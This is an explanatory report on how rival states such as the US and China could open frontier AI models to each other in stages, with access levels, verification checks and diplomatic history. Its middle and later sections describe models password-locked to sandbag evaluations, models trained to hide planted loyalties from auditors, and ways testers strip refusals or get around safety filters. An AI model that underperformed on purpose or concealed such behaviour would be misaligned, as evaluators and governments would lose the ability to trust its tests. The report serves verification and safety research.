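# Opening AI Models to a Rival State in Stages: Schedules, Checks and Reversals

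## What does it mean to open an AI model to a rival step by step?

In staged model access, two rival states let each other's experts examine their most capable AI models a little at a time. The experts might begin by asking a model questions and reading its answers. Later they might see some of its internal workings, and in the last stage they might work with nearly everything inside it. Each state gives more access only if the other does the same. As far as the public record shows, no two rival states have agreed on such a schedule.

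The United States and China show why anyone would consider opening a model in stages. In 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, had a model, Mythos, that was so good at finding flaws in software that the company would not release it to the public. telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* relays a New York Times report that a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access at a closed meeting in Singapore. They refused, and the request alarmed White House officials. By August, according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), officials in Beijing feared that Mythos could be used as a weapon against China and asked why Anthropic denied the country ordinary use of it. Washington, for its part, complained that Chinese companies were using American models to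 train their own. Beijing was also considering restrictions of its own. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) described meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese systems.

In any exchange of access, the host is the state whose model is being examined, together with the company that built it. The visitor is the rival's team of evaluators. Under a reciprocal schedule, each state acts as both host and visitor.

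### Why a visitor wants to look and a host resists

Two states might promise to release powerful models widely only after testing them for dangers to international security. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) use a rule of this kind as an example in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They note that a state may refuse to limit its own AI if it cannot trust the other to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave it at a strategic disadvantage. Examining the rival's model would provide some of the evidence needed for that trust, but the examiners would learn nothing about a second model that the rival never declared.

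A state may also want to learn of dangers that threaten both sides. In July 2026 two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, and that in one of ten attempts it completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a small corporate network. Beijing has as much reason as Washington to care about this result, because criminals could use such a model against targets in any country.

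The same test is also relevant to a third motive, avoiding overestimating the other side. Commentators had said that Kimi K3 rivalled some of the best American models. In the simulated attack, it reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks built from real flaws in the Chrome browser, it never ran code of the attacker's choosing, while the strongest models did so on 20 tasks on average. A government that had planned for an equal could relax somewhat, although the testers worked for the rival's government and its ally, and they called the results preliminary.

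Testing a model does not end such arguments, either. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports CAISI's estimate from its April 2026 test of the Chinese model. Fortune (2026), however, put the same model roughly level with two American models released that February and March.

The host has its own reasons to refuse access, and the first is the risk of theft. A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its files, by training another model on a large number of its outputs. This is called distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models in China, Fortune reported, and both have accused Chinese laboratories of distilling them anyway.

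Opening a model can also expose its weaknesses and shrink its developer's lead. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that testers who can retrain a model and probe its safety filters learn how to get around those filters. Testers may also pick up design choices that a competitor could copy. The paper is about companies and the outside evaluators they invite, and it concludes that safeguards such as confidentiality agreements, monitored accounts and escorted visits can probably contain these risks. That conclusion applies poorly to rival states, because a confidentiality agreement is hard to enforce against a foreign government and a rival's evaluators may have orders to report everything they see.

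### What there is to open

A language model is a program that takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. Its weights are numbers, adjusted during training, that store what it has learned. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines them as determining how the model prioritises different aspects of its input. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and, with enough computing power, can run, study or change it.

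When a user enters a question, the program passes it through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate numbers that arise on the way are the activations. Weights stay the same from one question to the next, while activations differ with every input, and researchers study them for signs of what the model is computing. At the end comes one score for each token that might follow. These raw scores are the logits. To turn the logits z into probabilities p, the program computes

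p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. With only three candidates, scoring 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The logarithm of such a probability is a log-probability.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on chosen data, which changes its weights. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. An examiner can use it to remove those refusals and see what the model can do without them. Both uses rely on gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would alter the result.

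In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) borrow from software testing a distinction between three kinds of access. With black-box access, the visitor can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's internals. The Kimi K3 test probably used this kind of access. The testers published on 23 July and Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July, so they were presumably querying a hosted copy.

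With grey-box access, the visitor also gets limited internal information, such as log-probabilities. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of giving a certain dangerous answer. A visitor who can only read outputs would need about a thousand tries to expect to see it once. A visitor who can get the log-probability of each token in that answer can add them up and calculate the chance from a single pass.

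White-box access lets the visitor work directly with the model's activations, gradients and weights. For example, a visitor could record the activations while the model answers questions and search them for a pattern that accompanies false statements. This might reveal deception that isn't apparent from the answers alone.

A variant between the last two matters a great deal to rivals. Casper and colleagues call it "de facto white-box" access, in which the visitor can run any analysis on the model indirectly but cannot copy its weights. In their comparison, it permits every technique for studying the model itself that full access does. If a host could enforce the restriction on copying against a determined state, it could open nearly everything and still keep possession of the model.

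Sources draw the lines between the three kinds of access differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access. Charnock and colleagues, who base three published access levels on the same distinction, classify fine-tuning on the visitor's own data as grey-box access and let visitors redefine what the training rewards only under white-box access. Two governments that agreed to "grey-box access" could therefore have agreed to different things, so a careful text would list each permitted operation.

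At least one government has drafted export rules that draw a line of this sort. In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology. They would exempt foreigners' use of those models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, where the user sends queries and the model stays on the company's machines.

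### The five parts of a schedule

No such agreement exists, so the outline below uses two invented states, A and B, to illustrate what a schedule would need. It has five parts: the steps, a matching duty, a check on each step, triggers, and rollback.

A step is one level of access, and the labels black, grey and white are not enough to define it. Charnock and colleagues separate what the visitor may do with the model, what the host discloses about it (such as its training data or internal test results) and how long the visitor has. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model released in 2025, had about a week. A and B might start by giving the visitor 20 working days to query one named model from a room on the host's territory, with a cap on the number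 of queries.

The matching duty obliges B to grant what A grants. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) describes a public demand for such symmetry. In August 2026 a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster insisted that Washington prove that American AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" talks. Even under equal terms, B can learn more than A from the same 20 days of questions if A's model is far ahead. The two sides may also differ in how open their models already are. NIST lists American tests of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, which CAISI could examine without a deal because their Chinese developers had published the weights. A Chinese negotiator might ask for credit for that openness, and an American one might answer that only unpublished models are worth bargaining over.

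Each step needs a check, because both parties can cheat. The host could present a weaker model than the one it uses, or train the model to score below its true ability, a practice known as sandbagging. The visitor could save the model's answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concede that many ideal technical checks are not yet feasible, and propose that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often take their place. This remedy is awkward for a schedule that begins with small steps, because inspecting a data centre may reveal more than questioning the model would, and so harm the host more than the step being checked.

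Triggers are conditions, fixed in advance, that start the next step, a pause or a withdrawal. A and B might agree to add access to log-probabilities once both teams have finished their tests and exchanged reports, to pause if either side misses a deadline, and to withdraw access if one side finds its model's answers in the other's training data. This still leaves open who judges whether a condition has been met.

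Rollback means withdrawing access already granted. It is administratively easy, because a host can close accounts and send evaluators home within a day. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred everyone without American nationality from two Anthropic models, and it lifted the ban less than three weeks later (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

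A host that ends a visitor's access stops further learning but can't take back what the visitor has already learned. A trade truce is easier to reverse. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that the September summit that produced a US-China channel for AI incidents also extended a trade truce by two months. If the truce lapses, both governments can restore their old tariffs and return roughly to where they were before.

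Sharing weights is the clearest example of a step that can't be reversed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that once a developer has put weights up for public download, no one can recall all the copies. A rival state might hold just one copy, but the host could hardly confirm that the rival had deleted it. Lesser disclosures are just as permanent, though many lose value with age. A test score is worth little once the developer has replaced the model, but a way around the model's safety filters may also work on its successor. A prudent host would therefore treat each step as permanent and rely on rollback only to protect what it has not yet shown.

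### First moves and talks about testing

A state can also open a model on its own initiative and hope that the rival will follow. This needs no treaty and can happen quickly, but it does not oblige the rival to do anything. Under a negotiated schedule, the host can put pressure on the rival by withholding the next step. If it publishes the weights outright, it loses all of that leverage at once. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how the United States could reassure other countries about its use of powerful AI, makes the related point that a country may have stronger mechanisms for backing its promises within an agreement among several countries than it has alone.

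Agreeing on how to test models is different from opening them, because two rivals could settle every detail of a test and still refuse to let each other run it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) analyses three joint testing exercises that an international network of government AI institutes published between November 2024 and July 2025. In work of this kind, institutes compare how they pose questions, which languages they use, and how they score the replies. They can do this on models that anyone can obtain, so no government has to open a closed one.

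Even talks disclose some information. Former American officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes further and recommends that the two states exchange reports on where their major data centres are and what their unreleased models can do. These reports would help each state judge how close the other is to dangerous systems, and would lay a diplomatic foundation for later verification. But each report would still be the host's own account, which the visitor could test with access to the model.

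In arms control terms, talks and access are both confidence-building measures, and neither limits what a state may build. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that such measures aim to reduce risk through transparency and cooperation, without agreed limits or reductions. A schedule of access becomes part of arms control proper only when the two states also promise some restraint and use the access to check that promise.

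## What has been proposed, and how far have governments gone?

No one appears to have published a complete schedule for rival states to open their AI models to each other, but parts of one exist in work written mostly for other purposes. Verification researchers have designed ways for one state to test another's model and trust the result. American and Chinese policy analysts have argued over whether their governments should exchange commitments or only share information, and several want to start with a small step and build on it. The two governments have agreed to hold talks and to warn each other of serious incidents.

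### Designs for testing a rival's model

Scher and Thiergart come closest to a plan for mutual testing. They discuss three things that states might want to verify about each other's AI, including whether the results of a model evaluation are authentic. Countries could want this, they suggest, to make sure that capabilities are advancing slowly or to support a claim about a particular model. They see three difficulties, which are confirming that the right model is being tested, keeping both sides' secrets from leaking, and making sure that the test measures the danger in question.

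In 2024, Scher and Thiergart proposed preventing leaks with a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. Only code that both states had approved would run there, and neither state would see the other's sensitive data. The enclave could also help show that the model being tested is the one the host uses. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-funded government. They also cautioned that the science of evaluation was at an early stage, and that many important properties of a model might remain impossible to verify even with perfect security.

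The proposed substitute for missing technology is inspection, which could start straight away. Inspectors would count the chips in data centres and install cameras to make sure none are removed. They would learn how much computing power the rival has at its declared sites, but very little about what its models can do.

Baker and colleagues, in a working paper for the research institute RAND, divide verification into four tasks. Two concern the computing that a state declares: confirming that its models and their outputs were produced as it says, and confirming evaluation results. The other two concern undeclared computing, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. Mutual model testing would mainly help confirm evaluation results. To cover all four tasks, they propose six largely independent layers of checks. Three rely on chips or devices attached to them, and three on people: whistleblowers,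 interviews with staff, and intelligence work.

Both studies give some guidance on what could come first. Baker and colleagues judge that the layers based on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, while a determined state could probably get around the hardware layers until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart likewise separate inspections from mechanisms that need years of development. But this order of technical readiness does not settle how much more of a model two governments should open after a successful first exchange, or what would count as success.

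The two studies also favour methods that let a visitor confirm a claim while seeing as little as possible of the host's models, data and code, whereas a schedule of access lets the visitor see more at each step. If confidential checks became good enough, the later steps might be unnecessary, because a visitor could confirm that a model scored below an agreed danger threshold without handling its activations. Until then, a state that wants strong evidence about its rival's models will probably have to accept some exposure itself.

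Both designs depend on governments wanting them. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political support. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near miss could create it by bringing rivals together quickly, as happened after the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. That is a reason to prepare before any agreement exists. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and friendly attacks on the proposed tools, so that governments in a crisis would have tested methods to choose from.

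### Which safety work rivals can share

Rivals could also develop some of these tools together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether each of four kinds of joint work could speed up dangerous AI everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or allow sabotage by a partner. It concludes that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification research and writing shared protocols than on shared infrastructure or evaluations.

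Their reasoning depends on what each kind of work reveals. Verification research mostly concerns ways to confirm a claim that both sides already know. Checking whether a developer trained a given model on a given dataset, for instance, reveals less than an open-ended search for what went into the model. Protocols record common knowledge, such as what counts as an AI incident and who should be told about one. Evaluations are harder to share because a test of whether a model can help with nuclear or biological weapons may contain information that a government keeps secret. A partner sharing infrastructure could hide a backdoor in the software or use the computing power for harm.

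Even the easier areas carry some risk. A state that helps to build a verification tool could plant a flaw that lets it fake compliance later, and inspectors in a data centre could learn about its hardware and weak points. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

The ranking by Bucknall and colleagues complicates staged access, because even the mildest step, putting questions to a rival's model, is an evaluation and so belongs to the harder group. Two states that followed the ranking would start with easier work. They might first agree on a definition of an incident and a common test procedure, then build a verification tool together, and only afterwards test each other's models. Bucknall and colleagues add that governments need not avoid the harder areas altogether.

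Some safety techniques may also be worth sharing even if they make a rival's models slightly more capable. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, imagines a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, and argues that Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. Nobody can measure safety that finely, so officials would have to judge each technique individually. Sheehan suggests that the two countries discuss their broader approaches to testing if direct technical exchange proves too risky.

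### Trade commitments or compare notes?

Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, opposes bargaining over any of this. Under what Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel", each country takes precautions for its own security, whatever the other does, and the two share warnings about new threats and methods of testing for them. Sheehan argues that binding agreements with real force are probably out of reach for now, and that the most important decisions will be made inside each country. In Sheehan's view, a government that adopted safety measures grudgingly, in return for looser American controls on chip exports, would not do the work properly. If that trade is all Chinese officials want, Sheehan thinks the United States should walk away.

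MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) take a similar position in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they test models for risks such as cyberattacks and help with weapons. Neither side would have to give anything in return for what it heard. Limits on models might come eventually, but "only after a gradual process of confidence-building" had restored a minimum of trust. They do not say how anyone would know when that minimum had been reached.

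Their example is the 2024 statement in which President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. On their account, each government would have kept humans in charge anyway, and the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. This is a useful model for promises that require little sacrifice, but less useful for a step such as white-box access, which a host would be unlikely to grant without something in return.

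Others do want to bargain. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants the talks to aim for agreements that constrain Chinese AI development and, to a lesser degree, American capabilities. Such limits would have to be mutual, since a state that restrains itself alone may fall behind. McGuire would still keep chip exports out of the safety talks. They also quote Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, who proposes a middle course: a crisis mechanism in which the governments define red lines on issues such as cyber operations and model theft.

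Beijing has signalled conditions of its own. Besides equal rules, the August post from the account affiliated with China's state broadcaster called for a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and mere technological competition, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The think tank welcomed this and proposed that the two governments agree on a definition, which would determine when they should slow AI development. That would be a trigger in the sense used here, but for restraint rather than for opening models.

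The same analysis quotes a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. This is perhaps the closest any public Chinese signal has come to mutual testing, but it does not specify whose models the two sides would test or what the testers would see. The Center for American Progress wanted a working group to find out. It also argued that the United States had largely met the demand for scrutiny of its own companies, since state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits from January 2028. A Chinese negotiator could reply that the federal government's framework for reviewing models was still secret.

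The case against bargaining is strongest where the two sides would trade different kinds of things, such as safety measures for chips. It is weaker against trading access for access, because a host with no enthusiasm for safety can still let visitors in to judge the model directly. Parallel talks are also limited, because they provide evidence about the officials taking part but not about what companies do. Sheehan concedes that Americans could not simply trust Chinese officials who claimed to be testing for a danger, but thinks dialogue often makes clear whether the other side has thought seriously about it. Even then, a company in the officials' country could release an untested model, and foreign experts would need the model itself, or reliable records of its tests, to find out.

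At a Brookings event in October, Kyle Chan, a fellow there, proposed a more gradual approach called "selective sharing", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The two sides would start by sharing limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and gradually add more. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, was asked at the event whether arms control was a suitable framework, and he said it was not. He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. Chan's plan proceeds in stages, as a schedule of access would, but it covers information about incidents, so a host could follow it for years without opening a model.

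Chinese academics tend to ask for reciprocity but say little about models. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, by aisafetychina, summarises several of their views. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University makes reciprocity the first principle of cooperation and applies it to incident reports, evaluation methods and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Cai's wording on red-teaming could mean either swapping techniques or letting foreign experts attack one's own models. Cai adds that China would not accept a passive role in risk assessments that the United States alone had defined.

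In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University comes closer to proposing a sequence. Xiao recommends that agencies in both countries first name emergency contact points, then develop these into fuller crisis arrangements. Meanwhile, a joint technical working group would compare evaluation methods and expectations for testing before release. Xiao thinks the main obstacles are political, and asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a round of talks. Xiao also faults Beijing for not publicly setting out a clear agenda.

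Disagreement over access underlies these proposals. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes Chinese researchers who argue that nobody can assess a system's safety properly without access to it. People in Washington can easily take this as a demand for sensitive American technology. A more practical problem, according to the same paper, is that neither government has a body with both the expertise to test advanced models and the authority to act on the results. CAISI, the American testing centre, can evaluate models but cannot control their release. Its nearest Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutions that does no testing itself, although some of its members do. Before starting a schedule, the two governments would have to decide who would visit and who could order a company to open its model.

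### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Official talks on AI had stopped for two years before the present round. The previous meeting took place in Geneva in May 2024, and accounts of why it failed differ. MacCarthy and Schonander blame a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. The Asia Society analysis puts more of the blame on the American side, where generalists from the National Security Council and the State Department led the talks without support from an institution that could evaluate models. The channel lapsed with the change of administration in Washington.

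President Trump and President Xi revived the subject in Beijing in May 2026. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had promised the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry confirmed an agreement to hold an intergovernmental dialogue but gave no details of its scope. Washington did not at first issue a matching statement.

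Bessent had said that talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. According to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026), the United States wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. American officials had also suggested that AI companies in both countries should police themselves and share information about such attacks. The two delegations then discussed AI during trade consultations, as Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September. Unofficial contacts were already well under way. Ruwitch's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) described an informal network of think tanks and universities that was bringing together experts from the two countries.

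Xi's visit to Washington that month ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The governments instead published separate statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. Both announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The American text used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and gave the date of the next exchange as by November, while the Chinese text used "AI" and said in November. Neither passage commits a government to test anything or to show the other a model. The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, Wu reported.

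Testing entered the official agenda on 10 November, when Bessent said in a speech in New York that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Sheehan, MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended something close to this in July. The exchange would let officials compare how they test their own models, but Bessent was stating one side's expectation before the meeting.

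A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Such a channel could one day support a schedule of access, since a visitor who found something alarming in a host's model would need someone to contact. The two governments would first have to agree on which findings warrant an alert.

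Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent gave a more specific account the next day, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. If China confirms this, it would extend the 2024 understanding well beyond nuclear weapons. But access to a model would not show whether either side had kept the promise, because that depends on how its commanders use the system.

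Nine days before the meeting, Bessent had expected an exchange of testing practices, but neither account mentions one. The tone was warm, with hand-holding and a brief hug, but Ng (2026) noted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers can rent in foreign data centres. The leaders are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

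### Access to the models themselves

There is no public sign that either government has offered to let the other examine a closed model. The known request, for Mythos, went to a company, not a government. MacCarthy and Schonander see some value in giving Chinese institutions the latest American models for defence against cyberattacks, but they would keep the subject out of the talks. They agree with Triolo that the idea is "politically radioactive" in the United States. American policy was moving towards restricting foreign access. MacCarthy and Schonander reported in mid-July that the government had relaxed its June ban on foreign use of two Anthropic models but still limited the more capable one, Mythos 5, to approved American users.

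One difficulty is that the two sides have different things to trade. Almost all Chinese models are open, as MacCarthy and Schonander point out, so Washington would give up more than it gained if the two swapped access on equal terms. This would change if Beijing went ahead with the limits on foreign access that it discussed with Alibaba and other companies, because China would then have closed models to offer.

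## What does each step show the visitor, and what does it give away?

Charnock and colleagues come closest to providing a ready-made list of steps. They sort outside access into three levels, AL1 to AL3. AL1 is a generous form of black-box access. Evaluators can question a variant of the model that lacks refusal training, read its reasoning, and switch off the filters that screen questions and answers. AL2 adds log-probabilities, the scores from the safety filters, and fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data. AL3 adds activations and gradients, and lets evaluators choose what the fine-tuning rewards. Rivals would probably want to start with less access than AL1 gives, such as the filtered product that customers use. They might also consider going beyond AL3 by sharing a copy of the weights.

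Charnock and colleagues grade information and time separately. A host can disclose minimal, substantial or comprehensive information about its training data, the deployed set-up, its own tests and its safety measures. Visitors get at least 20 working days at AL1 and AL2, and more than that at AL3. A host that wants to keep its training methods secret can sometimes give deeper access to the model instead, and log-probabilities can let visitors who are short of time manage with fewer samples. But more information doesn't always make up for limited access to the model. A visitor who can only ask the model questions will struggle to find a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret signal, even with the whole training dataset.

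Researchers disagree about the order of the steps. Casper and colleagues place fine-tuning a level higher than Charnock and colleagues do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives evaluators logits at its lowest level, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts having the training data as part of white-box access. For two governments, the right order depends on what each host fears. A host that worries most about misuse might show activations before it allows fine-tuning, because a little fine-tuning can make a model comply with dangerous requests. A host that worries most about copying would allow fine-tuning first.

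### Filtered queries

A visitor with ordinary access to a released model sees what a customer sees. If the model writes working attack code, the visitor knows that it can, but if it doesn't, the visitor can't tell whether it lacked the ability, followed its refusal training or was blocked by a filter. Charnock and colleagues add that rate limits may leave too few samples for sound statistics. They class this kind of testing as no access before deployment, a level below AL1.

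The visitor can't be certain which model wrote the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests over ten days to Claude, Anthropic's own family of models. If so, people who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi were reading an American model's answers.

Queries do let the visitor estimate how often a behaviour occurs. Suppose a model gives a certain kind of dangerous answer with probability p, independently each time. The chance of seeing none in n answers is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a rate of p with 95 per cent confidence, the visitor needs that chance to be 5 per cent or less:

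(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

If p is one in 10,000, n is about 30,000. A visitor who sees no occurrence in 30,000 answers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. Ten thousand answers would not be enough, because a model with exactly that rate would still show no occurrence 37 per cent of the time.

A computer can easily collect 30,000 answers over 20 working days, or 1,500 a day, but interpreting them is harder. The bound holds only for the mix of questions that the visitor sampled, so a model with a backdoor could give 30,000 clean answers and still be dangerous. The visitor also needs a reliable way to recognise the behaviour, since nobody will read every answer closely. Even a rate of one in 10,000 may be too high, because a product that answers ten million questions a day would then give the dangerous answer a thousand times a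 day.

This step gives away the model's answers, which a rival can use for distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and 3.4 million to Moonshot, but only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. A visitor who ran the 30,000-answer test for five different behaviours would collect about as many answers as DeepSeek allegedly did. Questions designed to provoke rare failures probably make poor training material, but the visitor writes the questions and could slip in more useful ones.

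### Queries with safeguards off and reasoning visible

Once the host removes the filters and the refusal training, the visitor can distinguish what the model refuses to do from what it cannot do. The model's written reasoning also helps, since it may show, for example, that a wrong answer came from a real gap in knowledge. This access is the core of AL1, and it gives the visitor a much better estimate of the model's most dangerous abilities.

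The visitor still has little protection against a host that cheats. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar contest run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. One team prepared five models and trained two to score below their true ability unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had 160 person-hours to find those two. It could question the models, study transcripts and use probes, which are simple detectors trained on activations. It identified one of the two, missed the other and wrongly accused all three honest models.

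The cheating models were hardest to catch when their makers had trained them to imitate a weaker model. A state that wanted to understate its progress could do the same, and Taylor and colleagues note that such direct training leaves no trace in the model's written reasoning. The game shows that a determined host can deceive a competent visitor at this step, but it involved one team of detectives and very few models, so it does not yield a general rate of detection.

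Clever questioning works better for finding hidden tendencies than hidden abilities. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted behaviours, including secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit to the behaviour when asked. They then had an AI investigator examine each model and make ten guesses. Using ordinary chat, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts. This rose to 58 per cent when a helper model wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue as raw text, outside the usual chat format. Many commercial products do not allow raw text, so an agreement that grants "queries" should specify which kinds. A host could permit raw-text queries without exposing any of the model's internals.

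The planted behaviours may have been easier to find than a state's real secrets. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that, for models with planted biases, the success of black-box audits correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model put its bias into words. A host that trained its model to keep a loyalty out of its text would remove much of the evidence the auditor relies on.

This step also gives away more than filtered queries do, because it reveals the model's reasoning, which is what distillers most want. Anthropic withholds Claude's full reasoning from customers. According to its September account, one Chinese laboratory tried to obtain it with more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Anthropic traced a far larger campaign, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, to Alibaba and found that it also targeted reasoning. An AL1 visitor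 would be entitled to see the reasoning. The visitor would also be able to use a model without refusals, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could use such a model to help with a cyberattack.

### Log-probabilities and logits

With log-probabilities, the visitor can calculate the chance of a particular answer directly. Take one of five tokens. Suppose that the model gives the first a probability of 0.1, and the next four, each given the tokens before it, probabilities of 0.05, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. The chance of the whole answer is the product of the five, which is 0.0001, or one in 10,000. Adding the natural logarithms gives the same result:

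−2.303 − 2.996 − 0.693 − 1.609 − 1.609 = −9.210, and exp(−9.210) ≈ 0.0001.

For a fixed string, such as a password or a line from a secret document, this saves the visitor tens of thousands of samples.

Unfortunately, most behaviours that worry governments are not fixed strings. "Gives useful help with a weapon" covers every answer that would help, in any wording and any language. The chance of the behaviour is the sum of the chances of all those answers:

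P(behaviour) = Σ P(answer), over every answer that counts.

Nobody can list every harmful answer a model might give. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. A visitor who adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it can think of therefore gets only a minimum for the true rate. If each harmful wording has a chance of one in a million, the true rate is one in 10,000 when there are 100 such wordings and one in 100 when there are 10,000. A visitor who checked only one wording cannot tell which case applies.

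When a model reasons before it answers, the calculation gives the chance of an answer after only one particular stretch of reasoning, and the model may reason differently next time. To get the overall rate, the visitor has to sample many stretches of reasoning and average the results. Log-probabilities can still make those samples more informative, but the 3/p rule remains the basic tool for broad classes of behaviour.

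Charnock and colleagues cite 2024 work by Nicholas Carlini and others showing that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. It is unclear how far this still holds for 2026 interfaces. Even if it does, those details fall far short of a working copy of the model. Distillation is probably the bigger worry, because log-probabilities show every token the model considered, not just the one it chose. In Taylor and colleagues' game, for example, training on a weaker model's full probabilities helped the cheating models pass for that model.

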